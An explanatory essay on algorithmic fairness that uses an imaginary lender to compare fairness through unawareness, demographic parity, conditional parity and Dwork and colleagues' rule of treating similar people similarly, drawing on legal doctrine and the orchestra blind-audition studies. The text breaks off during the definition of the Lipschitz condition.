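# Why dropping protected attributes and equalising selection rates do not guarantee fairness, and Dwork's catalogue of evils

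## Protected groups, proxies and selection rates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions can discriminate against people and how to prevent it. Banks use statistical systems to approve loans, employers use them to sift job applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Two remedies come up often, partly because they are easy to state. One is to withhold sensitive facts, such as race or sex, from the system. The other is to require the system to approve people from every group at the same rate.

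There are good reasons for each remedy, but neither guarantees a fair result. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued against relying on either one and proposed instead that a system should treat similar people similarly. Their argument uses a few terms, most of which can be illustrated with one imaginary lender.

### How a system learns a rule from past cases

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with records of past loans. Each record contains features, facts about the applicant such as income and credit history. It also contains a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which in this case is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the features to the label. It produces a formula that gives each new applicant a score, an estimate of the chance that a person with those features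 will repay. The lender then sets a threshold and approves applicants who score above it.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, put this in symbols. X stands for the features and Y for the label, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The ideal score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of repayers among all people whose features are x. The decision rule approves an applicant when r(x) is greater than the threshold t. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused good customer cost the lender the same, the best threshold is one half. If bad loans cost more, it should be higher. A lender with a fixed sum to lend has a simpler method, which is to go down the list from the top score until the money is gone.

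In practice nobody has the ideal score. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion possible kinds of applicant, so most kinds never appear in the lender's files. The algorithm has to generalise from the people who do appear.

The same three authors warn in their book's *Introduction* that past examples almost always reflect old prejudices and existing inequalities, and that finding patterns in such data often means reproducing them. The label can be a problem too, because somebody has to choose it. Arrests are used as a substitute for crime and performance reviews for good work, and these substitutes introduce their own distortions. Even "creditworthiness" is a category that lenders devised for their own purposes, rather than a trait that people have or lack. A lender's records also show repayment only for applicants who got a loan.

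These problems do not make human judgment safer. The *Introduction* also cites a 2002 study by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn, in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than manual underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. The complaint against automated decisions is narrower than a complaint against statistics, because it is only that a rule can be accurate on average and free of hostile intent, yet still treat some people unfairly because of the group they belong to.

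### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. Under US law, these include race, sex, religion and disability. Dwork and her co-authors write S for the protected group, and T here means everyone else.

Blindness, also called fairness through unawareness, means withholding the protected attribute from the decision rule. If a lender's rule doesn't use race or sex, two applicants who differ only in race or sex get the same score.

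Other fields may carry the same information as a deleted protected attribute. A proxy is a permitted feature, or combination of features, that carries information about the protected attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time they wrote had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals very little, but a long browsing history contains hundreds of such weak clues, which together can identify a person's sex fairly reliably. When the remaining features reveal group membership almost as well as the deleted attribute, the data contain a redundant encoding of it.

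A proxy for a protected attribute can also have a legitimate use. Income differs between groups in many countries, so it carries some information about group membership, but it also bears directly on whether a person can keep up repayments. A lender who dropped every feature that correlates with race might have no features left to base a decision on. The existence of a proxy therefore does not settle whether a decision is discriminatory, and much of the disagreement over blindness is about how to separate using a feature to predict repayment from using it to stand in for group membership.

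### One lender and 1,000 applicants

Suppose 500 people from S and 500 from T apply to a lender for loans of equal size. Of these, 150 from S and 300 from T would repay. The lender has money for 450 loans, exactly enough for everyone who would repay.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here repayment. It is 30% in S and 60% in T. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here the lender's approval of a loan.

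Now give the lender perfect foresight, so that it lends to exactly the people who would repay.

| | S | T | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Base rate | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Loans, with perfect foresight | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 60% | 45% |

The lender makes no mistakes, and members of T are twice as likely as members of S to get a loan. The lender's attitude to S did not cause this difference. When a lender approves all repayers and nobody else, each group's selection rate equals its base rate, so unequal base rates always produce unequal selection rates.

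Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, is the requirement that selection rates be equal:

P(approved | S) = P(approved | T).

With 450 loans and two groups of 500, parity means 225 loans to each group, a selection rate of 45%. The 2011 paper also allows for approximate parity, in which the two rates may differ by no more than a chosen amount ε. For a yes-or-no decision that condition is

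|P(approved | S) − P(approved | T)| ≤ ε.

The lender with perfect foresight has a gap of 0.30, which would fail any strict choice of ε.

Exact parity equivalently means that the decision gives no clue to an applicant's group. Under perfect foresight, S makes up half of the applicants but only a third of the borrowers (150 of 450) and about 64% of the people refused (350 of 550). Anyone who learned that an applicant had been refused could therefore guess S and be right more often than not. Under parity, S would make up half of both the borrowers and the people refused, so the same guess would be right only half the time.

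Two other statistical tests of fairness are equal error rates and calibration. Equal error rates require the lender to refuse the same share of the people who would repay in each group, and to approve the same share of those who would not. Calibration requires a score to correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups, so that 70% of applicants who score 0.7 repay, whether they belong to S or to T. A lender with perfect foresight passes both tests because it makes no errors in either group, but it fails parity, so "fair" has more than one reasonable statistical meaning.

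The example is deliberately simplified in the lender's favour. It assumes that whether each applicant would repay is already settled and that the lender's decision cannot change it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that real decisions often break this assumption. Lending clearly can, since a borrower who could have managed a cheap loan may default on an expensive one. The example also takes the gap between 30% and 60% as given, though past exclusion from good jobs or from credit could have produced it. Someone who thinks it did may see the 150 loans to S as continuing an old wrong, however accurate each decision was, while someone else with the same figures may see 450 correct decisions and nothing to repair.

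### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two theories that roughly match the two remedies. One, disparate treatment, means making a decision because of a protected attribute, whether openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. The employment law firm Ogletree describes it as intentional discrimination, which a claimant can prove with direct or indirect evidence, including data.

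Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral. Proving it does not require showing intent to discriminate. For example, a requirement that warehouse staff lift a very heavy weight would exclude more women than men, so the employer would have to show that the job requires such lifting.

Blindness and parity correspond only loosely to the laws on disparate treatment and disparate impact, respectively. An employer can remove the field for race and still commit disparate treatment by choosing a postcode rule to keep out the same people. Disparate impact law requires a justification for rules that produce very unequal selection rates, but it does not require equal rates.

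The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) sets out a well-known rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, in hiring guidelines that date from 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, so they may not last.

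The four-fifths rule covers hiring, not lending, but it gives a sense of scale. S's selection rate of 30% is half of T's 60%, far below the four-fifths line. To reach the line while making 450 loans, the lender would have to give at least 200 to S and at most 250 to T, for rates of 40% and 50%. Only 150 people in S would repay, so at least 50 of the loans to S would default. The rule is weaker than parity, which would require 225 loans to S, but it still conflicts with perfect prediction when base rates are this far apart.

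### The 2011 paper and its two complaints

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their motivating case came from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal article, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, about a tracking company called [x+1] that could profile a stranger from a single click on a website. It correctly identified one visitor as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. The company got some details wrong, but the card issuer Capital One still used its guesses to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its site.

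According to Dwork and colleagues, [x+1] sorted people into 66 groups with names like "White Picket Fences", a segment of parents aged 25 to 44 with some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One then chose a credit card offer, with particular terms, for each group. Dwork and colleagues warned that this method risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit, but they did not present evidence that Capital One had done it.

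A card issuer in this position does not need to ask anyone's race, because it sees a market segment that summarises browsing, shopping and location, any of which may be a proxy for race. The paper's first objection to blindness is that deleting the protected attribute fails when months or years of online activity encode the same information. This encoding can do harm even if nobody at the company knows about it.

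The second complaint concerns parity, the requirement that selection rates be equal across groups. Dwork and colleagues grant that parity has attractions, including that it neutralises redundant encodings, because a person's outcome no longer indicates their group if both groups receive each outcome at the same rate. But they call parity inadequate as a definition of fairness because it constrains only the totals. A lender could pick its 225 borrowers in T with care and its 225 in S at random, and the selection rates would still match. A reliable applicant in S who lost out in that draw would have good reason to object despite the equal totals.

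Dwork and her colleagues propose a definition of fairness that works at the level of individuals. It relies on a similarity metric, which gives each pair of people a number for how differently a lender may treat them in a given task. An appendix lists six discriminatory practices, which they call "evils", that a definition of fairness should prevent.

Supporters of blindness would regulate what information the lender's rule may use and accept whatever split of the 450 loans results. Supporters of demographic parity would regulate the split. Dwork and colleagues would require the lender to give any two applicants who are alike for the purposes of lending nearly the same chance of a loan, whichever group each belongs to. This requirement would not directly regulate either the information used or the split.

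## The case for leaving protected attributes out

The moral case for blindness is that a decision about a person should depend on facts about that person, not on what other members of the same group tend to do. Suppose the lender knew only whether each of its 1,000 applicants belonged to S or T. Its best estimate would be a 30% chance of repayment for everyone in S and 60% for everyone in T, so it would give all 450 loans to people in T. It would turn down the 150 people in S who would have repaid because the other 350 would not have. Defenders of blindness think the lender would have wronged those 150 people, even though its estimates are correct as averages and it bears S no ill will.

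One objection is that every statistical score works this way. An applicant with two missed payments gets a low score because other people with two missed payments later defaulted. The usual reply is that missed payments are at least the applicant's own conduct, whereas nobody chooses their race, and race has long been an excuse for excluding people. That reply seems right but incomplete, because applicants don't choose their parents' wealth either, and few people want to ban every feature that reflects it.

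The matching principle in American law, anticlassification, holds that the state should not sort people by race for any purpose. Its best-known statement is Justice John Marshall Harlan's 1896 dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which called the Constitution "color-blind" when the rest of the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages. The majority reasoned that separation implied nothing about either race's worth. Supporters of anticlassification conclude from this that officials are bad at telling harmless racial classifications from harmful ones, so forbidding them all is safer. A rival tradition, antisubordination, holds that the law should stop practices that keep a group in an inferior position, which may require officials to consider race.

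Congress applied a similar idea to private lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction (Black, Bogen and colleagues, *The Fair Lending Model*, 2026).

### What makes the rule practical

A rule against using protected attributes is easy to state and check. An inspector can read the list of inputs to a lender's formula and see whether it includes race. Nobody has to decide how large a gap in selection rates is tolerable or how similar two applicants are.

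The lender also doesn't need to ask for anyone's race. To check parity, it would have to record or guess each applicant's group so that it could measure selection rates for S and T, and the law often limits such records. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites American rules against creditors collecting applicants' race or sex (mortgages are an exception) and the European Union's data protection law, which restricts collecting data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinion.

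The simplest argument for leaving out protected attributes is that it stops open discrimination. Suppose a hostile manager at the lender turns away 30 of the 150 people in S who would repay. Everyone in T who would repay already has a loan, so the 30 spare loans go to people in T who will default. S's selection rate falls from 30% to 24%, and T's rises from 60% to 66%. The manager couldn't do this without knowing applicants' groups or having some other clue to them.

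### The orchestra auditions

This last argument is about human judges. A person's prejudice against women can affect a decision only if they have some sign that the candidate is a woman. An employer who removes that sign can prevent the discrimination without finding out who is prejudiced or changing anyone's mind.

The best-known evidence comes from American symphony orchestras, most of which began to audition players behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Some laid a carpet to muffle footsteps, because the sound of shoes could reveal a candidate's sex. Before about 1980, women made up no more than 12% of any of the five highest-ranked orchestras.

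Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds from the late 1950s to 1995. Orchestras adopted screens at different times and for different rounds, so they could compare results with and without one. In a simple comparison, women did slightly worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted more women, including weaker players, though they could not show this directly. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both ways.

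| Share who succeeded | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary round, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Hired, over the whole audition | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

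Women did better behind the screen at every stage except the semifinals. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries may have deliberately advanced women at that stage, which was possible only when the juries could see them. But some of these percentages are based on very few people. In the finals, women succeeded in four of 17 appearances with a screen and two of 23 without one.

Goldin and Rouse then ran regressions that held each musician's fixed ability constant. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing, relative to a man's, by about 11 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. In finals the gain was 33 points, with a standard error of 18. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated effect on being hired from a whole audition was about one point, which was also not significant. A separate analysis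 of 1,128 new players at 11 orchestras suggested that blind auditions made a new hire 25% more likely to be a woman, again with a wide margin of error. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary semifinal result, and based their conclusion on the weight of the evidence.

The study became famous for reporting a 50% increase in women's chances, a figure critics challenged about two decades later. Jonatan Pallesen, in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, noted that the main regressions contained only one nominally significant result, with a p-value of 0.042, and that correcting for the eight tests in the same table raises it to about 0.33. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, objected to drawing strong conclusions from such noisy estimates and had trouble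 finding the 50% figure. Goldin replied, according to The Jakarta Post (2019), that the figure applied only to certain stages and came from the musicians who had taken part in both blind and non-blind auditions. Her explanation is consistent with the table's first row, where the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% is an increase of 48%.

The critics are right that this study can't establish the size of the effect, and it is only weak evidence for or against there being one. Later work on orchestras mostly supports the screen. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) found that blind auditions also led orchestras to hire more Asian musicians. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,339 performances from the later rounds of auditions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. When juries could see the players, they tended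 to choose whichever sex was in the majority on that instrument, but this preference disappeared when a screen was used. If so, a screen helps a woman who plays the trombone and a man who plays the flute, as one would expect if it removes a stereotype instead of simply favouring women.

A screen blocks favouritism as well as hostility, though, which is one reason why trials of anonymous job applications have had mixed results.

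### What carries over to a learned rule

An orchestra's screen works partly because it lets so little information through. Each candidate plays set excerpts for five or ten minutes, and the musicians Goldin and Rouse interviewed said that jurors who tried to guess a player's identity were usually wrong. A lender's file contains much more information about an applicant.

Some of the benefit carries over. If the lender's formula has no field for group membership, no programmer can explicitly set a higher threshold for S. But a learning algorithm uses whatever predicts the label, unlike a prejudiced person whose dislike of S may not be triggered if group membership is hidden. If group membership predicts repayment, features that reveal group membership will too, to some degree.

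The ideal score for a blind rule shows how this happens. Write r_S(x) for the share of repayers among people in S with features x, and r_T(x) for the share in T. Then

r(x) = P(S | x) · r_S(x) + P(T | x) · r_T(x).

The score is an average of the two groups' repayment rates, weighted by how likely someone with these features is to belong to each group. Suppose the lender knows only its applicants' postcodes, and repayment within each group doesn't depend on postcode. One postcode has 450 applicants from S and 50 from T, and the other has 50 from S and 450 from T. The first postcode scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 and the second scores 0.57, so the lender makes all 450 loans in the second. If it picks borrowers there at random, about 45 loans go to S and 405 to T, for selection rates of 9% and 81%. The rule is blind to group, since neighbours from S and T have the same chance of a loan,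 but postcode affects the score only because it indicates which group an applicant is likely to belong to.

The best defence of blindness follows from the same formula. If the permitted features capture everything about repayment that differs between the groups, then r_S(x) and r_T(x) are equal for every x, so the weights have no effect and the algorithm gains nothing from working out who belongs to S. A lender with detailed records of income, debts and past payments may come fairly close to this, but how close has to be measured and will vary from lender to lender.

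Better features don't fix another difference from the audition screen, which hid candidates from the people making the decision. Deleting a field hides it only from the finished rule. If an orchestra trained an algorithm on its hiring decisions from the 1960s, the labels would reflect the preferences of juries who could see the players. A lender that uses repayment as its label has less of this problem than one that uses its loan officers' old decisions.

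### Removing suspected proxies as well

Many supporters of blindness accept the point about postcodes and would extend the ban to proxies. Lenders in the United States already do something like this. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending, and found that firms commonly review a model's features one by one. Reviewers ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and test whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. One interviewee described a red list of variables that modellers may not use, a yellow list of those that need further analysis, and a green list of those with a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

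Many of these firms also have a separate compliance team hold the data on race and run the tests, so that the people who build the model never see either. One engineer complained that when a model failed, the modellers would be told only that they had to change it, without access to the analysis that would show them how. Another firm gave its modellers an automatic tool for estimating bias but capped the number of runs, fearing that enough runs would give them indirect access to the demographic data.

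The stricter version loses some of the advantages of blindness. Measuring a feature's correlation with race requires data on race, so lenders that don't collect it often estimate race from surnames and addresses. An inspector also can no longer check compliance just by reading a list of fields, because someone has to decide how strongly a feature can correlate with race before it must be excluded. Lenders use credit scores, for example, even though the scores differ between racial groups, on the grounds that they bear directly on repayment.

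Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, offers a test to make that decision more consistent. It finds the most revealing value of each feature and measures how many times as common that value is inside the group as outside it. This catches cases that an overall correlation misses, such as a rare answer that almost nobody outside the group gives. The lender still has to choose the cut-off above which a feature fails. In the postcode example, living in the first postcode is nine times as common in S as in T, so postcode would pass with a cut-off of 19 and fail with a cut-off of 3, the two values Sharma uses for illustration.

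Removing a proxy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. Using Californian census data, Sharma trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and found that schooling was a proxy for one small racial category. When schooling was removed, the chance that the model would rank a random high earner above a random lower earner fell from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma proposes altering the feature instead, so that it reveals less about the group. In one set of trials, this kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

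The coloured lists and Sharma's test both examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a proxy made up of several features, as Sharma acknowledges. Lenders try to catch such proxies by also testing the model's decisions for disparate impact, which again requires knowing or guessing who belongs to which group.

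## The case for equal selection rates

A lender must find every proxy in a formula before removing them all. Demographic parity makes that search unnecessary because it constrains the lender's decisions directly. It rules out a split such as lending to 9% of S and 81% of T, which the blind postcode rule produces, whether the cause is postcode, browsing history or something nobody has thought of. The lender could comply by making 225 loans in each postcode instead of 450 in one, which would give each group about 225 loans.

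### What parity guarantees

Dwork and colleagues set out the guarantee in a proposition. Write M(x) for the outcome that applicant x receives, and O for any set of possible outcomes. If a rule satisfies parity up to a gap of ε, then according to the proposition

|P(M(x) ∈ O | x ∈ S) − P(M(x) ∈ O | x ∈ T)| ≤ ε

and

|P(x ∈ S | M(x) ∈ O) − P(x ∈ T | M(x) ∈ O)| ≤ ε.

The upper inequality extends the condition on approval rates to any set of outcomes. A lender that offers a cheap loan and an expensive one must give each at nearly the same rate in both groups, so it can't comply while steering S towards the expensive one.

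The lower inequality means that an applicant's outcome gives almost no information about their group, which is why parity neutralises redundant encodings. The features may still reveal who belongs to S, but the lender can't use them to give S worse outcomes overall, as it could under blindness.

The lower inequality is reliable only when parity is exact and the groups are the same size, as the lender's are. If S were a tenth of the applicants, exact parity would make S a tenth of the borrowers. A borrower would then probably belong to T, but would be just as likely to do so as any applicant. Approximate parity is a weak guarantee when outcomes are rare. If the lender makes a special offer to five people, all in S, the two groups' offer rates differ by only one percentage point, but anyone who gets the offer can be identified as a member of S.

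Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) point out in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that parity also holds after later processing. If a tracking company sorts people into market segments at equal rates for groups S and T, a card issuer that looks only at the segment will also make each of its offers at equal rates. This is no longer guaranteed if the issuer adds its own information.

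### When the records are wrong

So far the example has assumed that 150 people in S and 300 in T would repay. Suppose instead that those figures come from the lender's files, which are wrong, and that 225 people in each group would really repay.

This can realistically happen. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that some repayment records cover only formal banks, so they miss loans repaid within immigrant communities that lend informally. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which lenders let men, but not women, delay payments, so equally reliable borrowers end up with different credit histories.

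A formula that matched the faulty files perfectly would refuse 75 people in S who would repay and lend to 75 in T who would not. An auditor who checked it against the same files would find no errors in either group, so it would pass a test of equal error rates. It would fail parity, which doesn't use the files. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, call this disparity amplification, meaning that the gap between the groups' outcomes is larger than the real gap between the groups. They prove that equal error rates can't rule it out when the records are inaccurate.

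In 2020, when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in England, the regulator, Ofqual, set grades with an algorithm that matched the past. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) explains that it fitted each school's grades to that school's earlier results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results therefore got lower grades than they deserved, and this affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils disproportionately. The paper argues that the algorithm worked as designed, and distinguishes "bias preserving" measures of fairness, which take the existing pattern of outcomes as the standard, from "bias transforming" ones such as parity, which do not. The case is better evidence against trusting history than for equal rates, though, since the eventual remedy was to raise grades to match teachers' predictions for individual pupils.

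Labels that depend on someone's opinion raise the same worry. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, give the examples of judging whether a CV suits a job or whether a social media post is offensive. The annotators' prejudices can then become the algorithm's ground truth. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts parity because, when the only labels come from a possibly biased crowd, there are no correct answers for measuring errors.

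*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) defends the opposite view, that using the true labels is a safeguard, because parity ignores how many people in each group have the outcome. Much of this dispute is about how far to trust the labels, and that will differ between a record of loan repayment and a manager's opinion. Parity doesn't correct bad labels in any case. A lender who must make 225 loans in S still has to choose the 225 people, and will probably rank them using the same faulty files.

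### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace such disputes to assumptions that people rarely state. They separate the qualities a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's real ability to repay, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a credit history. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect those qualities nearly accurately. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are nearly the same in those qualities, whatever the measurements show.

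The second assumption supports parity. Friedler and her co-authors prove that if the groups are alike, a rule that gives them similar outcomes can't discriminate, where discriminating means distorting the differences between groups more than the differences within them. If S and T start out alike and get similar outcomes, the process can't have favoured either. Yeom and Tschantz add that a perfectly accurate lender would already satisfy parity if the groups were equal, but would have to give up some accuracy to satisfy it if they were not.

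Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, the gap between 30% and 60% is real, so the argument for parity fails. The truth may also lie between the two assumptions, with the groups differing somewhat and the records exaggerating the difference. Friedler and colleagues point out that parity would then discriminate against the group that is really better at the task.

Yeom and Tschantz handle the middle ground with a number α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. They would allow a gap in selection rates no larger than α times the recorded gap. With α = 0, this rule requires parity. With α = 1/3, the lender's recorded gap of 30 percentage points would justify a gap of 10 points, or 200 loans to S and 250 to T. But the lender can't calculate α from its own records, because their accuracy is in doubt.

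"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, so the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. Friedler and colleagues mention this reading and treat it as mathematically the same as the first. Hertweck and colleagues think the two should be kept separate. Groups may have equal ability now, or they may have had equal potential at birth but now differ in ability because of "life's bias", such as worse schools. In Binns's lending example, women might really repay less often because they are more likely to be single parents. Parity would then compensate for a real disadvantage instead of correcting a false record.

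Foulds and Pan argue for compensation using an image from President Lyndon Johnson in 1965. Two people run a race, one of them in shackles. When the judges remove the shackles, that runner is 40 yards behind, and just letting the race continue would not make it fair. Foulds and Pan also regard equality between groups as good in itself, and accept that people will disagree about this, partly along political lines. They are answering Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2011 paper. Hardt wrote that any paper adopting parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", though he allowed that parity could suit some applications.

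The argument from compensation seems sound for some goods but doubtful for loans. If the files are wrong, parity gives loans to people in S who can repay. If life's bias is the cause, the extra loans go to people who, as things stand, will default, and Mitchell and colleagues note that a default can damage the borrower's credit. Also, not every difference in upbringing calls for a remedy. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents reading bedtime stories to their children, which some philosophers consider a perfectly just source of advantage. They conclude that knowing whether a gap arose justly isn't enough to decide whether to require parity.

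### Representation and ease of checking

Some arguments for parity don't depend on how a gap arose. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that parity is equivalent to demographic representativity, meaning that the people selected have the same demographic make-up as the pool. Representativity matters most where everyone has an equal claim. Ritov and colleagues give the example of public secondary schools, which often admit pupils by lottery because a family's background should not affect its access to a public service. A lottery satisfies parity on average without anyone having to measure merit.

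The applicant pool may be unrepresentative. If the lender's advertising discouraged most people in S from applying, equal selection rates among applicants would not correct that exclusion.

Parity is also easy to check. An auditor needs only the number of applicants and the number of loans granted in each group. To compare error rates, the auditor would also have to know how many of the 550 people refused would have repaid, which nobody ever finds out. Even finding out whether the 450 borrowers repay may take years. The lender can also keep its formula secret. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, observe that methods which adjust a system's outputs need only the predictions and each person's group, not access to the model. Unlike blindness, parity requires the lender to record or estimate group membership.

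### A target or an alarm

A lender can treat parity as a target and change its decisions until the selection rates match, or use it as a warning and investigate when they differ. American regulators use the four-fifths rule for hiring in the second way, treating a violation as evidence that calls for a justification. Vendors of hiring software nevertheless treat the rule as a hard constraint, according to research by Raghavan and co-authors that Hertweck and colleagues cite.

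Yeom and Tschantz favour using their tests as an alarm. They deliberately offer no method for forcing a model to pass, because they think that would treat the symptom and might introduce another kind of discrimination. The lender's investigators might find that it needs better records because its files omit informal loans. Or they might find that postcode is standing in for group membership because the lender knows too little else about its applicants, in which case it needs better features.

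Using equal selection rates as an alarm requires much weaker assumptions than using them as a target. We only have to believe that a gap as large as 30% against 60% deserves an explanation, even if there may be underlying differences between S and T. But the gap alone doesn't establish unfairness. Ritov and colleagues discuss a finding by the American Civil Liberties Union that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They object that this gap alone doesn't prove that police targeted Black people, since rates of cannabis use might differ. Someone has to find out whether they do, and then decide whether that difference adequately justifies the gap in charges.

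### Parity within levels of a legitimate factor

Conditional parity builds the excuse into the test. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate factor Z:

P(approved | S, Z = z) = P(approved | T, Z = z) for every value z.

For mortgages, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) suggests income as the factor. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants divide as follows.

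| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| High income: applicants | 100 | 400 |
| High income: would repay | 70 (70%) | 280 (70%) |
| Low income: applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Low income: would repay | 80 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

A lender with perfect foresight still approves 30% of S and 60% of T. But it approves 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups, so it satisfies conditional parity, and income accounts for the whole gap.

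Comparing selection rates within departments instead of overall can reverse a conclusion about bias. In autumn 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. As Ritov and colleagues recount, an analysis by department found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

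What the condition requires then depends on the choice of Z. With no factor, it is ordinary parity. If Z is whether the applicant repays, it becomes equal error rates. Mitchell and colleagues note that if Z includes every permitted feature, any blind rule passes. The postcode rule that gave 90% of its loans to T would therefore pass. A lender can thus look for a factor that lets its rule pass, a risk that *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes as gaming the system.

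*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) stresses that the choice is not a mathematical one. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the example of salaries, where working hours can be an acceptable explanation for a gap between men and women but being a husband or a wife cannot. Even working hours are debatable if women work fewer hours because they do most of the childcare. Income is debatable too if employers have kept S out of well-paid jobs. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) would leave the choice to legal experts or specialists in the field, but the researchers had none available and chose arbitrarily for their own tests.

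Adding more factors soon makes the groups too small to compare. Five yes-or-no factors would split the lender's applicants into 32 groups of about 31 people each, and some groups might contain nobody from S. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) warns that testing every combination of factors would also turn up gaps due to chance. It proposes reporting the size of the gap that remains after conditioning, without a pass or fail mark, as evidence for whoever must judge whether the discrimination is illegal.

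## The case for treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues require that any two people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. Because they compare people in pairs, their requirement still applies when groups are too small to compare.

This gives an applicant grounds for complaint that parity does not. The lender that picks its 225 borrowers in S at random, but all 225 in T from the 300 who would repay, meets parity. Yet someone in S who would repay has a 45% chance of a loan, while an equally reliable person in T has a 75% chance. Comparing those two people is enough to prove a violation of Dwork's principle, whereas a breach of parity shows up only in figures for whole groups. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, argues that proof from so few people is the mark of an individual notion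 of fairness.

### A rule that assigns chances

An ordinary threshold treats some nearly identical people very differently. If the lender approves every score above 0.5, an applicant with 0.51 gets a loan and an applicant with 0.49 does not. Moving the threshold only changes which similar applicants it separates. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if applicants vary continuously, with no gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that treat similar people similarly are to approve everyone or reject everyone.

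Dwork and colleagues therefore use a randomised rule. It gives each applicant a probability of each outcome, then picks one outcome at random according to those probabilities.

The rule also needs a similarity metric, which gives each pair of applicants x and y a distance d(x, y), here between 0 and 1. Applicants at distance 0 must have exactly the same chances, and at distance 1 there is no restriction. The metric is specific to the task, since two people can be very similar as borrowers and quite different as violinists.

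The Lipschitz condition connects the metric to the rule. If M(x) stands for the probabilities that the rule gives applicant x, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

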